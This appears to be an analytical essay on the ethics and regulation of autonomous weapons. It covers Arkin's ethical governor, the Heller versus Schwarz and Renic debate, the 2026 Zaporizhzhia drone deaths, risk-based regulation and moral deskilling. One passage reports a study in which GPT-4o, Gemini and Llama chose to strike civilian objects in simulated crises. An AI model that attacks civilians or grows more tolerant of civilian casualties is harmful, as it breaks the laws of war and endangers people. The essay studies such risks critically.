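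The governor tries the largest bomb first. It discards the release points that would damage the clinic. The others would spare the clinic but partly collapse the farmhouse, which the software counts as medium harm. Level two allows only low harm, so the governor moves on to a small missile. From one release point, the missile would probably do no more than break the farmhouse windows, so the drone fires it from there.

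If staff had rated the convoy at level three, the governor would have accepted the bomb, which might have killed the family. It would not have evaluated the missile, because the search stops at the first weapon that passes.

One of the team's demonstrations shows the same feature. An enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The simulated drone also carried four small missiles, each with a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb. If the chances are independent, firing all four would have given about a 59 percent chance, with far less danger to the taxi. A commander could defend either choice, but the duty to take precautions requires someone to consider both. The order in which the algorithm tried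 the weapons determined its choice.

### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin's argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* rests on a comparison between robots and real soldiers. He told The New York Times in 2008 that his hypothesis was that intelligent robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". A robot would only have to commit fewer crimes than the soldiers it replaced, a standard that would be easy to meet in some wars.

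Part of the reason is that grief and fear can lead soldiers to kill civilians. Arkin wrote that robots can be "designed without emotions that cloud their judgment" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz, *Crimes of Dispassion*, 2023). A robot also has no life of its own to protect, so it can wait for better evidence when a soldier would feel forced to shoot.

Fear probably contributed to the Vincennes shootdown, so the argument has some force. But the captain was also protecting a crew of several hundred people, and that reason not to wait would have applied equally to a robot defending the ship.

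Arkin openly assumed that machines will eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians in the confusion of battle and report accurately how certain they are. The governor does not provide these abilities, but every later step depends on them.

### Whether programmers can encode the law

In another demonstration, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the programmers had classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. That result depended on how the programmers interpreted the law, and someone also had to decide how many metres from a landmark counted as "near". The law protects important cultural property from attack, but it does not generally forbid an attack on soldiers near such property. A monument can also lose its protection if an army uses it for military purposes, and lawyers could dispute whether an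 ordinary cemetery qualifies as important cultural property.

The cemetery rule is stricter than the law, so a mistake in it would mean the army loses a target. A rule that mistakenly allowed an attack the law forbids would kill people who should have been safe. For example, no sensor detects whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, so a programmer might have the weapon check for a rifle instead. That test would make a target of an armed shepherd guarding his flock and miss an unarmed lookout directing mortar fire by phone.

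Some rules are much easier to encode than others. A robot can reliably stay inside a marked zone or keep a set distance from a hospital, because people have already identified these places and marked them on a map. But the map may be wrong. A governor that relied on the US record of the Minab school would not have blocked an attack on it.

This suggests a more modest version of Arkin's idea, in which the software can block attacks but never authorise them. A missing or badly written prohibition would then leave the decision with a person, as it is now. The main danger would be that staff trust a check that does not exist, as officials described after Minab.

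### Giving proportionality a number

The governor uses a table to compare civilian harm with military advantage, so staff have to rate the target's importance in advance. That importance may change. Three trucks bringing ammunition to a battle matter more than the same trucks going home empty. A commander who learned that the trucks were empty might call off the attack, but the governor would keep using the original rating until someone changed it.

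Like the collateral damage worksheet, the table leaves a record. Investigators could see from it that someone had allowed "medium" harm for a level-three convoy, but not why.

The governor also discards doubt about the target. Once the drone's certainty that the trucks are military passes 90 percent, the later steps treat them as military. But a well-calibrated certainty of 94 percent means that about six of every 100 such convoys are civilian. If each civilian convoy carried six people, 100 attacks would kill about 36 civilians who were left out of every harm estimate. In Knight's terms, this is a risk rather than an uncertainty only if someone has measured the error rate in that war.

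### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

Neil Renic, who teaches ethics at the University of New South Wales, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, challenge the premise that calm killers are safer. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. They accept that soldiers commit crimes out of rage and fear, but argue that governments and armies have also committed atrocities calmly, by sorting people into categories and processing them.

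During the Second Boer War, British forces swept the countryside and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the body count, which encouraged troops to count almost anyone as an enemy. One American medic called it "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but state plainly that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. They claim that the process of killing in these cases has common features, which autonomous weapons would strengthen.

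A system that kills by category ignores everything about a person that falls outside the category, so the people it targets lose their individuality. According to one intelligence source, analysts in the American drone programme stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector" before anyone had asked whether killing him was justified.

Renic and Schwarz think the people who do the killing are also degraded. They borrow three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. In authorisation, people hand their judgement to an authority, which here could be a machine that seems more rational than they are. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so a programmer thinks about an error rate, an operator thinks about a procedure, and neither has an obvious moment to ask whether the attack is right. Dehumanisation makes victims seem less than human, and Kelman thought it also made perpetrators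 lose their sense of acting on their own values.

The historical cases show that a lack of passion does not prevent atrocities. They are weaker evidence about a governor, because people did the killing in all of them. A robot with working prohibitions might have refused some orders that soldiers obeyed, but a commander who wanted a high body count could have switched the prohibitions off. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about where the danger lies, because a governor can prevent only the harm that the people who control its rules allow it to prevent.

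The evidence about operators is mixed. Renic and Schwarz's view is supported by the Israeli officer who said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made his work easier, and by President Obama's remark, which they quote, that the machinery of drone strikes "started becoming too easy". But they also acknowledge many accounts of drone crews who felt close to the people they watched and suffered for it. They conclude that the dehumanisation in that programme was mainly a matter of policy. If so, removing the operator could make things worse, because using the weapon would no longer depend on the one person who might be reluctant.

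### Heller's defence and the published reply

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapons in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023, writing that on obeying the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He argued that critics compare machines with thoughtful, compassionate soldiers, whereas real soldiers anchor on first impressions, stereotype strangers and see what they expect to see. He added that training does little to correct these biases in complex situations.

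Heller also denied that autonomous weapons make decisions. He argued that they carry out rules that people have programmed, and that armies have long attacked without knowing exactly whom they would hit. The CAPTOR naval mine, for example, releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Troops sometimes fire into a suspected enemy position to find out whether anyone is there. Heller's most difficult challenge for critics is that rejecting autonomous weapons on principle would mean forbidding them even if they killed fewer civilians.

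Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied in the same journal with *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They deny that any critic's case depends on soldiers being good. They argue that lawmakers wrote the law of war for people who are flawed but understand what it means to kill someone. A soldier firing into a suspected position has that understanding even without knowing who is there. They also reject the comparison with mines, because newer weapons would use AI to identify a much wider range of targets.

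Their most effective point is about Heller's evidence. He cited a company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy to show that machines can recognise objects well enough. To show that they can tell real guns from fake ones, he relied on a promotional video for a scanner that was "nearly 95%" certain. The scanner's makers designed it to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure indicates how a weapon would perform in a ruined city where people are trying to deceive it.

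Schwarz and Renic are less convincing on current practice. They cite a report that people using Maven could approve 80 targets in an hour, in a rapid series of "Accept, Accept, Accept". The report is a good reason to distrust how armies use AI, but a person approved each target, so it also supports Heller's view that human involvement is a poor safeguard.

### Treating ethics as an engineering problem

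Schwarz and Renic also argue that Heller's comparison changes what people mean by ethics. Heller lists human biases and discusses how to remove them, much as an engineer might list the faults in a robot. If good conduct consists of perceiving accurately and applying rules consistently, people will look like defective machines. The comparison excludes from the start anything that can't be measured, such as knowledge gained from experience or an understanding of what death means.

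Arkin's governor was designed to count any permitted response as ethical. Suppose an 18-year-old enemy soldier is sitting on a wall, eating his lunch. The law allows a sniper to shoot him but doesn't require it. A human sniper might decide that his death would achieve nothing and let him live. The governor can't make that judgment or show mercy. The robot fires if an order requires it to engage enemy soldiers and otherwise holds its fire, so whether it spares him depends on how someone wrote the orders.

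Civilian deaths matter to everyone, so it is still reasonable to measure them. If one weapon killed half as many civilians as another, that would be a strong moral reason to use it. Schwarz and Renic show that ethics involves more than such a count, but not that the other considerations are important enough to justify the extra deaths from using the other weapon.

### What each side has to assume

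Arkin's and Heller's arguments depend on three predictions: that machines will identify people at least as well as soldiers do in the places where armies use them, that armies will write restrictive rules and leave them switched on, and that the number of attacks will not rise enough to cancel the gain in accuracy. Nobody has tested Arkin's hypothesis by comparing the governor with soldiers in similar situations.

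Schwarz and Renic combine two arguments that need different support. The first is that real autonomous weapons will make more mistakes than their advocates expect. This is reasonable now, but some of Schwarz and Renic's evidence on computer vision comes from a 2020 survey, and each improvement in the technology will weaken the argument. The second is that a machine should not select people to kill, however accurate it becomes, because it cannot understand what it is doing.

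Anyone making the second argument has to explain why the process matters so much to the person who dies. The late human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, said that the target of a machine has no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Losing that chance matters where a soldier could see the target's face or a white flag, but much less under artillery fire, where the gunner cannot see the target either. The argument is therefore stronger against machines that would replace soldiers at close range than against those that would replace a distant bombardment. A family who would survive only if the army used the machine might reject the argument altogether.

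A governor that can only block attacks by human crews needs the fewest of these assumptions. It leaves the decision to attack with the crew, and it can save lives even if it recognises only hospitals. Arkin's claim about emotion would hardly matter for such a system, because the crew would still have emotions.

### Language models in simulated wars

Arkin imagined explicit rules that people could read. Many newer systems use language models, which learn tendencies from text, and nobody can list all the rules they follow. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets. The models played nations in 90 simulated multi-turn crises set in three regions.

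All three models chose to attack civilian objects, in breach of the duty of distinction, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini's 0.90. Drinkall also scored the simulated civilian casualties that the models accepted, using a measure based on the US military's casualty cut-off. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones.

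Software without anger can therefore become more tolerant of civilian deaths as a conflict continues. This counts against the simplest version of Arkin's premise, but not against his design, which relied on fixed prohibitions as well as a lack of emotion. A governor could have removed every object labelled "civilian" from the models' options. That would have prevented all the civilian strikes in a simulation, where the labels are correct by definition, but in a war somebody would first have to label the objects correctly.

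Drinkall compared the models with one another, so the results don't show whether human officers would have done better. All three models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The large gap between Llama and Gemini will probably stay relevant the longest. As Drinkall points out, an army that chooses a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

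### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), reported that the drone had been choosing its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites an analyst at an American think tank who called these the first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian weapon.

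According to the Ukrainian officials and experts behind the investigation, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station. As it approached, its software was supposed to pick out the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone never reached a tank, because it failed to steer around the building. In the more common kind of AI-guided drone, an operator chooses the object and the software only keeps the drone on course towards it.

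The drones had cameras but no antennas for receiving commands. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) had warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that such drones might escape conventional detectors. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas could simply be following a programmed route, so missing antennas do not prove that it selects targets. Better evidence comes from a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer, which Ukrainian experts said held images of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone should attack.

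Outsiders must rely on those experts for what the code contains, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters photographed two other drones that failed to explode, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Meduza adds that Ukraine is testing its own AI systems that select targets in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

The drone described in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) compared shapes on a camera with shapes from its training. A propane tank looks much the same at an army depot as beside a petrol pump, and the published accounts mention no check for people nearby. The article reports analysts' concern that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that this drone interpreted any law.

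The moral judgements, or failures of judgement, came earlier. Someone chose a petrol station in a city as the destination, and someone else decided that the software should look for propane tanks. A station that fuels army vehicles may be a military target, but an attacker would have to establish that and then consider the customers and neighbours. There is no public evidence that anyone did. Local authorities say that Russia's targets in the area have included petrol stations as well as military sites.

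On this account, Heller is right that people wrote the rules and the weapon carried them out. The people who picked the station and the commanders who approved the weapon should clearly answer for the attack, if investigators can identify them. Arkin's governor would have helped only if the Russian military had wanted it to. An army that regards petrol stations as targets could enter "propane tanks must be engaged" as an obligation, and the governor would treat it like any other.

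The drone had no antenna. A drone without a radio link is very hard to jam, which is a good military reason to leave the link out. But without the link, nobody could watch the approach, see people near the pumps and turn the drone away, as the duty to take precautions may require. The operators had sent it to a petrol station, so they might not have turned it away even if they could.

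## Risk assessment as a way to regulate autonomous weapons

A drone that looks for propane tanks and cannot receive commands is more dangerous in a city than at an isolated army fuel depot. A rule that simply banned or allowed the drone would treat the two places alike. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that regulators assess the risk of a particular weapon in a particular setting. Depending on the result, the rules could range from a voluntary code of conduct to a complete ban.

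Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote the preprint with Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. They note that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates civilian AI by level of risk, does not cover military AI. The preprint's latest sources date from 2024.

### What the assessment counts

The method adapts a framework that the UN's climate panel uses for the dangers of climate change. Assessors begin with four "determinants" of risk:

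- Hazard is whatever could cause harm. It depends on the size of the warhead, how far and how long the weapon operates, how well it recognises targets and whether it goes on learning.
- Exposure covers whoever and whatever is within reach, such as civilians, nearby troops, bridges and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is what makes them likely to suffer. Some people cannot leave because they are poor or disabled, and some rely on medical devices that a strike could disrupt.
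- Response covers the measures that reduce harm, from geofences and remote shutdown to outside audits and liability law.

These factors can add up, reinforce one another or set off a chain reaction, as when one malfunction leads to repeated attacks. Assessors also consider outside pressures, such as politicians' demands to put a weapon into service before engineers have finished testing it. Regulation also has risks, since a strict rule might block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

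The assessors then judge how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and read off a rating. Blanchard and colleagues offer this matrix as a starting point:

| Severity of harm | Under 20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
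| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Finally, they grade the evidence behind the likelihood as strong, medium or weak. A likelihood under 20 percent based on weak evidence may deserve the same rating as a well-supported likelihood of 20 to 40 percent.

### The same weapon at sea and in a city

Suppose an army has a munition that circles for up to two hours, searches for the signal of one type of military radar and dives at the radar when it finds one. The two-hour figure is invented.

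| | Open sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | One warhead, two-hour search | The same |
| Exposure | A few merchant ships | Apartment blocks and a hospital |
| Vulnerability | Small crews with lifeboats | Patients and old people who cannot leave |
| Response | The operator can call off the attack | Jamming often blocks the recall signal |
| Severity if it goes wrong | Serious | Major |
| Likelihood per mission | 1% | 25% |
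| Evidence | Strong, from 300 sea trials | Weak, from simulations |
| Rating | Negligible | High |

The army now shortens the search to 30 minutes and makes the weapon destroy itself if it loses its radio link. Its analysts estimate that these changes cut the likelihood in the city to 15 percent, which lowers the rating to "low". But the estimate is still based on simulations, so the adjustment for weak evidence moves the likelihood up a band and the rating returns to "high". The army can run better trials or keep the weapon at sea.

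The example also shows a weakness in the matrix, which does not specify whether the likelihood applies to a mission, a campaign or the weapon's whole service life. An army could get a better rating by choosing the shortest period. A 10 percent chance of major harm counts as low, but if an army flies ten independent missions with that chance, the probability of major harm at least once is about 65 percent, which counts as extreme. The lowest band also includes both a chance of one in six and a chance of one in a million. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that risk analysts have criticised such matrices and mention continuous scales as a possible improvement.

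### How much risk is acceptable

A rating does not determine whether anyone should accept the risk. For that, the proposal adds "risk appetite", the amount of risk a community is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. One way to make it explicit is a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy for weighing conflicting principles:

W = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is how seriously the weapon would interfere with a principle, such as distinction. C is how important it is in the situation to achieve the weapon's purpose, such as national security. Wx and Wy are the values the community gives to the two principles in general. A high result favours protecting the first principle, and a low one favours tolerating the weapon.

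If the general values are equal, with I at 4 and C at 2, the result is 2. If the army persuades everyone that C is 16, the result drops to 0.25, although the danger to civilians has not changed. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers themselves, partly because people could see them as arbitrary.

A lawyer might object that distinction is a duty, which no amount of military benefit can outweigh. Defenders of the formula could answer that every weapon sometimes hits civilians by mistake, so the law already tolerates some chance of it. That is true, but the formula sets no upper limit on that chance, so regulators would have to add one.

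Blanchard and colleagues compare their levels of tolerance with a British industrial-safety standard, without adopting it as their own rule. Under that standard, companies must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are unacceptable and others are broadly acceptable. For risks in between, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

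Industrial methods of risk assessment do not necessarily suit autonomous weapons. People who live near a factory may earn wages there and can complain to a regulator or vote for a stricter law, while an enemy's civilians gain nothing from the weapon and have no such recourse. The army that decides whether another safeguard is practicable would also lose targets or soldiers by adding it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a risk matrix, but it excludes any system with an autonomous war-fighting capability.

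Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide what level of risk is acceptable, but admit that it is hard to define a global community for this purpose. The existing UN forum consists of states and works by consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that any member can block a proposal, and that the members agreed in November to develop an accord by 2028.

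### The case for grading weapons by risk

The term "autonomous weapon" covers very different machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) contrast systems that intercept incoming rockets with systems that look for targets of opportunity in populated areas, and argue against applying a single standard of human control to both. A speaker in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) said that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that militaries generally use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but warns that they are loosening those limits.

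Grading also makes people put their judgments in writing. In the radar example, someone had to record that jamming blocks the recall signal and that the city figure came from simulations. A commander who wants to use the weapon there must either dispute those entries or accept the rating. The US collateral damage worksheet does not record the quality of the evidence or who could escape.

### What testing can measure

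If the munition completes 300 trials at sea without attacking a wrong target, and real missions resemble the trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent, which makes this a measured risk in Knight's sense.

Suppose the city's airport has lost its civilian radar and installed an old military set of the same type the weapon targets. Nobody planning the trials thought of this. Another 3,000 trials at sea would give the army a far lower estimate of the error rate but would not help it discover the problem. Testing can estimate the rate of failures that testers thought to look for, or that happen to occur in the conditions they chose. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions.

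The framework handles risk best of Wynne's four kinds of not-knowing, provided the trials are relevant. It handles uncertainty fairly well. If planners know that the building beside a radar might be an empty office or a shelter full of people, but don't know how likely each is, they can record that their knowledge is weak, which raises the rating. Wynne might still object that the method replaces an unknown probability with a higher one, and so treats uncertainty as another kind of risk.

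The airport radar is a case of ignorance. Blanchard and colleagues want assessors to examine what they know with unexpected events in mind, which may prompt a useful search. But assessors cannot estimate the likelihood of an event that none of them has imagined.

Indeterminacy would arise once the enemy learned how the weapon worked and moved its radars onto hospital roofs. The 25 percent figure was based on a city where radars stood in car parks, so it would no longer apply. Assessors could revise it, but only after somebody noticed the change, perhaps because a strike had set a hospital on fire.

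### How states and campaigners use uncertainty

Governments and campaigners also argue over how much anyone knows about these weapons. An essay on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, about the UN talks around 2022, describes both sides as creating or removing uncertainty to suit their aims.

Governments that oppose a ban have asked for more research before anyone acts, or insisted that states agree on a definition before negotiating. Some define autonomy so strictly that no existing weapon qualifies, which leaves nothing to regulate. But US officials have also said that testing can help ensure the weapons work as intended and within the law. An opponent of a ban can therefore argue both that the dangers are too uncertain to justify a treaty and that the weapons are predictable enough to use.

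Campaigners have tried to make the danger seem more certain. The film *Slaughterbots* shows a catastrophe in vivid detail, which can make such an event seem more likely. Campaigners have also cited a UN report about a Turkish drone in Libya, although it is unclear whether the drone was choosing its own targets. Earlier, they had said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, which helped governments that called new rules premature. They have since relied more on the argument that it is wrong to kill people on the basis of sensor data, however accurate the weapon, because this argument does not depend on forecasts.

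The essay is persuasive about tactics, but it goes too far in calling uncertainty a social construct. How often a weapon mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier does not depend on how diplomats describe it. New evidence can also make a tactic less effective. The essay observed that campaigners had no photographs of victims or testimony from survivors, but the deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia have since weakened the claim that the harm is hypothetical.

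The dispute over what people can know continued in 2026 over a draft UN text that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged that some delegations saw no shared interpretation of the terms in that part of the text. The final report dropped all four requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it. The lack of a shared interpretation may be a real difficulty, but it is also a reason to agree on definitions, which any system of risk ratings would need.

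Blanchard's method would weaken one of these tactics, the use of uncertainty to postpone rules. Weak evidence would raise a weapon's risk rating and so become a reason to restrict it. A government could get around this by declaring that its secret trials provided strong evidence, so outside inspectors would need to see the results. The proposal lists external audits as a possible safeguard, but armies have been reluctant to publish even basic facts about systems such as Maven.

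### Ruling out unpredictable weapons

In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, before anyone weighs their benefits. One reason, which the ICRC gave in its 2018 report on ethics, is that there may be no way to assess a probability if a system is inherently unpredictable, and the risk matrix requires one. If a weapon keeps learning after its trials, the trial results no longer describe the weapon in use.

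Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban needs a threshold, and that people might accept a highly unpredictable weapon if its effects were negligible. The Red Cross agrees that no weapon is completely predictable. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group (GGE on LAWS), narrows the disagreement. It would prohibit use when a weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A munition that can only strike inside an empty square of sea could be allowed under this rule even if nobody can predict its path, because its effects are limited.

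A ban and the weighing formula differ mainly in how they treat a weapon that fails such a test but would be very useful. The ban excludes it, whereas the formula could permit it if the military benefit were large enough.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two further rules that don't require estimating probabilities. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is always a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The second rule would protect the bus, but it might not protect the airport with the old military radar, because the weapon would misidentify the airport as a permitted target.

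Risk assessment and fixed bans are compatible. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that their method could support a two-tier system, which prohibits some weapons and regulates others. Project Ploughshares' *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons* similarly favours regulation by risk while requiring human control over the selection and attack of targets in every case.

Precaution could also address the problem of ignorance, because an army can limit the damage from a failure without foreseeing it. If a weapon has one small warhead, 30 minutes of fuel and no means of attacking twice, an unforeseen failure will probably kill fewer people than it would with a larger weapon. The UN draft includes such limits on duration, area, types of target and number of attacks.

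Staged deployment is another possible reply. The army would use the munition at sea first, then against remote bases, and move closer to towns only if independent inspectors found few errors at each stage. Some failures would then appear where they could do little harm. But a good record at sea is weak evidence of how the munition would perform in a city, and the army would still be testing it on the residents of the first city. An army losing a war would also have a strong reason to skip the earlier stages.

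## Practical wisdom: proposals to protect officers' judgement

Even with a risk rating, someone has to decide whether a munition's good record at sea justifies using it near a town. This takes what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires and act on it. Some philosophers and military instructors fear that officers who use targeting software will gradually lose this ability for lack of practice, a loss they call moral deskilling.

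### The argument for moral deskilling

Sociologists had long used the word "deskilling" for what happened to machinists when factories bought automatic tools. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the idea to soldiers' moral judgement. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral skill comes from practice. People become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone honest, until they can see for themselves whom to tell, when and how.
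2. Deciding when to use force is a skill of this kind. Officers learn it by making such decisions, seeing what follows and hearing from more experienced people.
3. Automation takes over these decisions and leaves officers to approve or veto them.
4. Approving and vetoing is too narrow a task to teach the skill, especially if one person oversees dozens of machines and has a fraction of a second to object.

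If all four are true, armies will end up with officers who cannot supervise the machines either, because overruling a decision well requires knowing how to make it. The first supervisors may bring that knowledge from earlier jobs, but their successors would have nowhere to learn it.

Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. A professional commitment to fighting honourably encourages restraint between enemies and helps a society welcome its soldiers home. People living where the bombs fall may reasonably care more about the number of mistakes, and Vallor accepts that any moral assessment must take a fall in civilian deaths into account.

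In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz also blames speed and screen design. Ethical thinking is slow and often has no correct answer, whereas interfaces prompt people to act, as a red notification dot on a phone does. Officers who rarely face moral problems lose what some military ethicists call "ethical muscle memory", the ease that comes from having thought about a similar problem before.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to decision-support systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They add that deferring to a machine is itself a habit. A captain who approves 40 sound recommendations a day for a year makes no mistakes, but she practises only approving. Ringquist and Thompson also think that officers who routinely ignore a useful tool lack prudence, so they don't propose abandoning the software.

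### Whether officers are losing the skill

Vallor, Schwarz, and Ringquist and Thompson cite no study that tested officers' moral judgement before and after years of working with such software. Vallor calls deskilling "an empirical question" and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing so they could do harder work. Ringquist and Thompson describe how Israeli forces used Lavender but decline to say whether it deskilled their leaders. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls deskilling a tangible threat, but this is also a prediction. Researchers at the Australian National University treat the question as open in the HMI project's *TWCF Project Description*.

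The nearest evidence concerns skills other than moral judgement. Schwarz relies on Mary Cummings, who listed skill degradation among the drawbacks of automated decision aids, and assumes that ethical thinking degrades too. Schwarz also acknowledges that there is too little research on military interfaces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. That could mean the tools weaken people's thinking, or that weaker thinkers rely on the tools more.

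The argument also assumes that officers had good practice before the software arrived. By Vallor's own account, practice teaches a skill only if people learn from their mistakes, and an officer who approves air strikes may never find out who died. The US military made no site visits when it assessed civilian deaths in its 2025 operations. An officer could approve strikes for 20 years, with or without software, and gain confidence but little skill. The software may therefore erode less skill than the argument suggests, and telling officers what their strikes did might help them more than taking the software away.

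An army could test whether targeting software deskills officers. It would give new targeting officers realistic cases, some with a moral problem that nobody points out, such as a playground beside a fuel depot. Half the officers would then work with the software for two years and half mostly without it, and at the end everyone would do new cases unaided. If the officers who had used the software missed more of the problems than they had at the start, and the others did not, the software would be the likely cause. The test could measure fairly well whether officers notice moral problems, but how well they weigh them would be much harder to score because examiners would disagree about the right answers.

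### Judgement as a limited supply

The philosophers Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that officers of good character can responsibly use systems whose workings nobody can trace. In their view, an officer can apply practical wisdom to the software itself by learning how it tends to behave and what its limits are, as a handler gets to know an animal.

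One proposal treats judgement as a supply that decisions use up and rest restores. Under this proposal, an officer should by default avoid opaque systems, and should hand a task to one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the critical decisions ahead of her. For example, a commander coping with an enemy build-up might know that a second front would overwhelm her. If it opens, she might let software launch interceptors at incoming missiles and keep judging other matters herself. If an officer can't be trusted to assess her own limits, her superior should withhold the system.

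The rule is also Wood and Rebera's answer to deskilling, because officers who follow it delegate rarely and get plenty of practice. On an imaginary meter that runs from 100 down to 0, an officer who has delegated anything should finish the day close to 0. If she finishes well above that, she delegated too much. Wood and Rebera concede that they have no sure remedy if officers always delegate the same narrow task and lose that one skill.

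An officer who uses up nearly all her judgement every day has little left for an emergency at midnight, and exhausted people are bad at telling how exhausted they are. A more basic problem is that the rule treats the workload as fixed. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day can truthfully say that her staff will run out of judgement, and the rule then lets her delegate, even though she could have ordered fewer strikes. The comparison with an animal handler is also imperfect, because a handler usually sees the dog's mistakes, while a targeting officer may not learn of the software's.

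Rebera and Wood (2025) argued earlier that soldiers' virtues still matter in technological war, and cited the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. The example counts against the idea that distance alone destroys virtue. But a drone pilot watches the target and decides whether to strike, which is the practice Vallor wants to preserve, while an analyst who approves names on a list gets much less of that practice.

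### Alexander on moral enmeshment

Cummings suggests that machines can act as a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible for killing. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues that operators of autonomous weapons may instead become morally "enmeshed" with them and feel that the weapons' acts are their own. Alexander worries that this could cause moral injury, the lasting damage to people's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong.

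Alexander supports the idea in three ways. The sociologist Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool act together as a new unit, and Alexander compares this with the Marines' creed, in which a Marine and a rifle "become part of each other". He also points to bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. Finally, he borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something worse than a bystander's regret, and an operator might feel the same about a weapon's mistake.

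The example of the lorry driver makes the idea plausible. The robots support it less well, because soldiers can grieve for a machine that protected them without feeling guilty about what another machine does. Alexander calls the article a "theoretical exploration", and its only data come from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. But drone pilots still take part in every decision to fire, and a diagnosis of depression does not measure moral injury. In the Belgian experiment, cadets who worked with an AI reported feeling less responsible.

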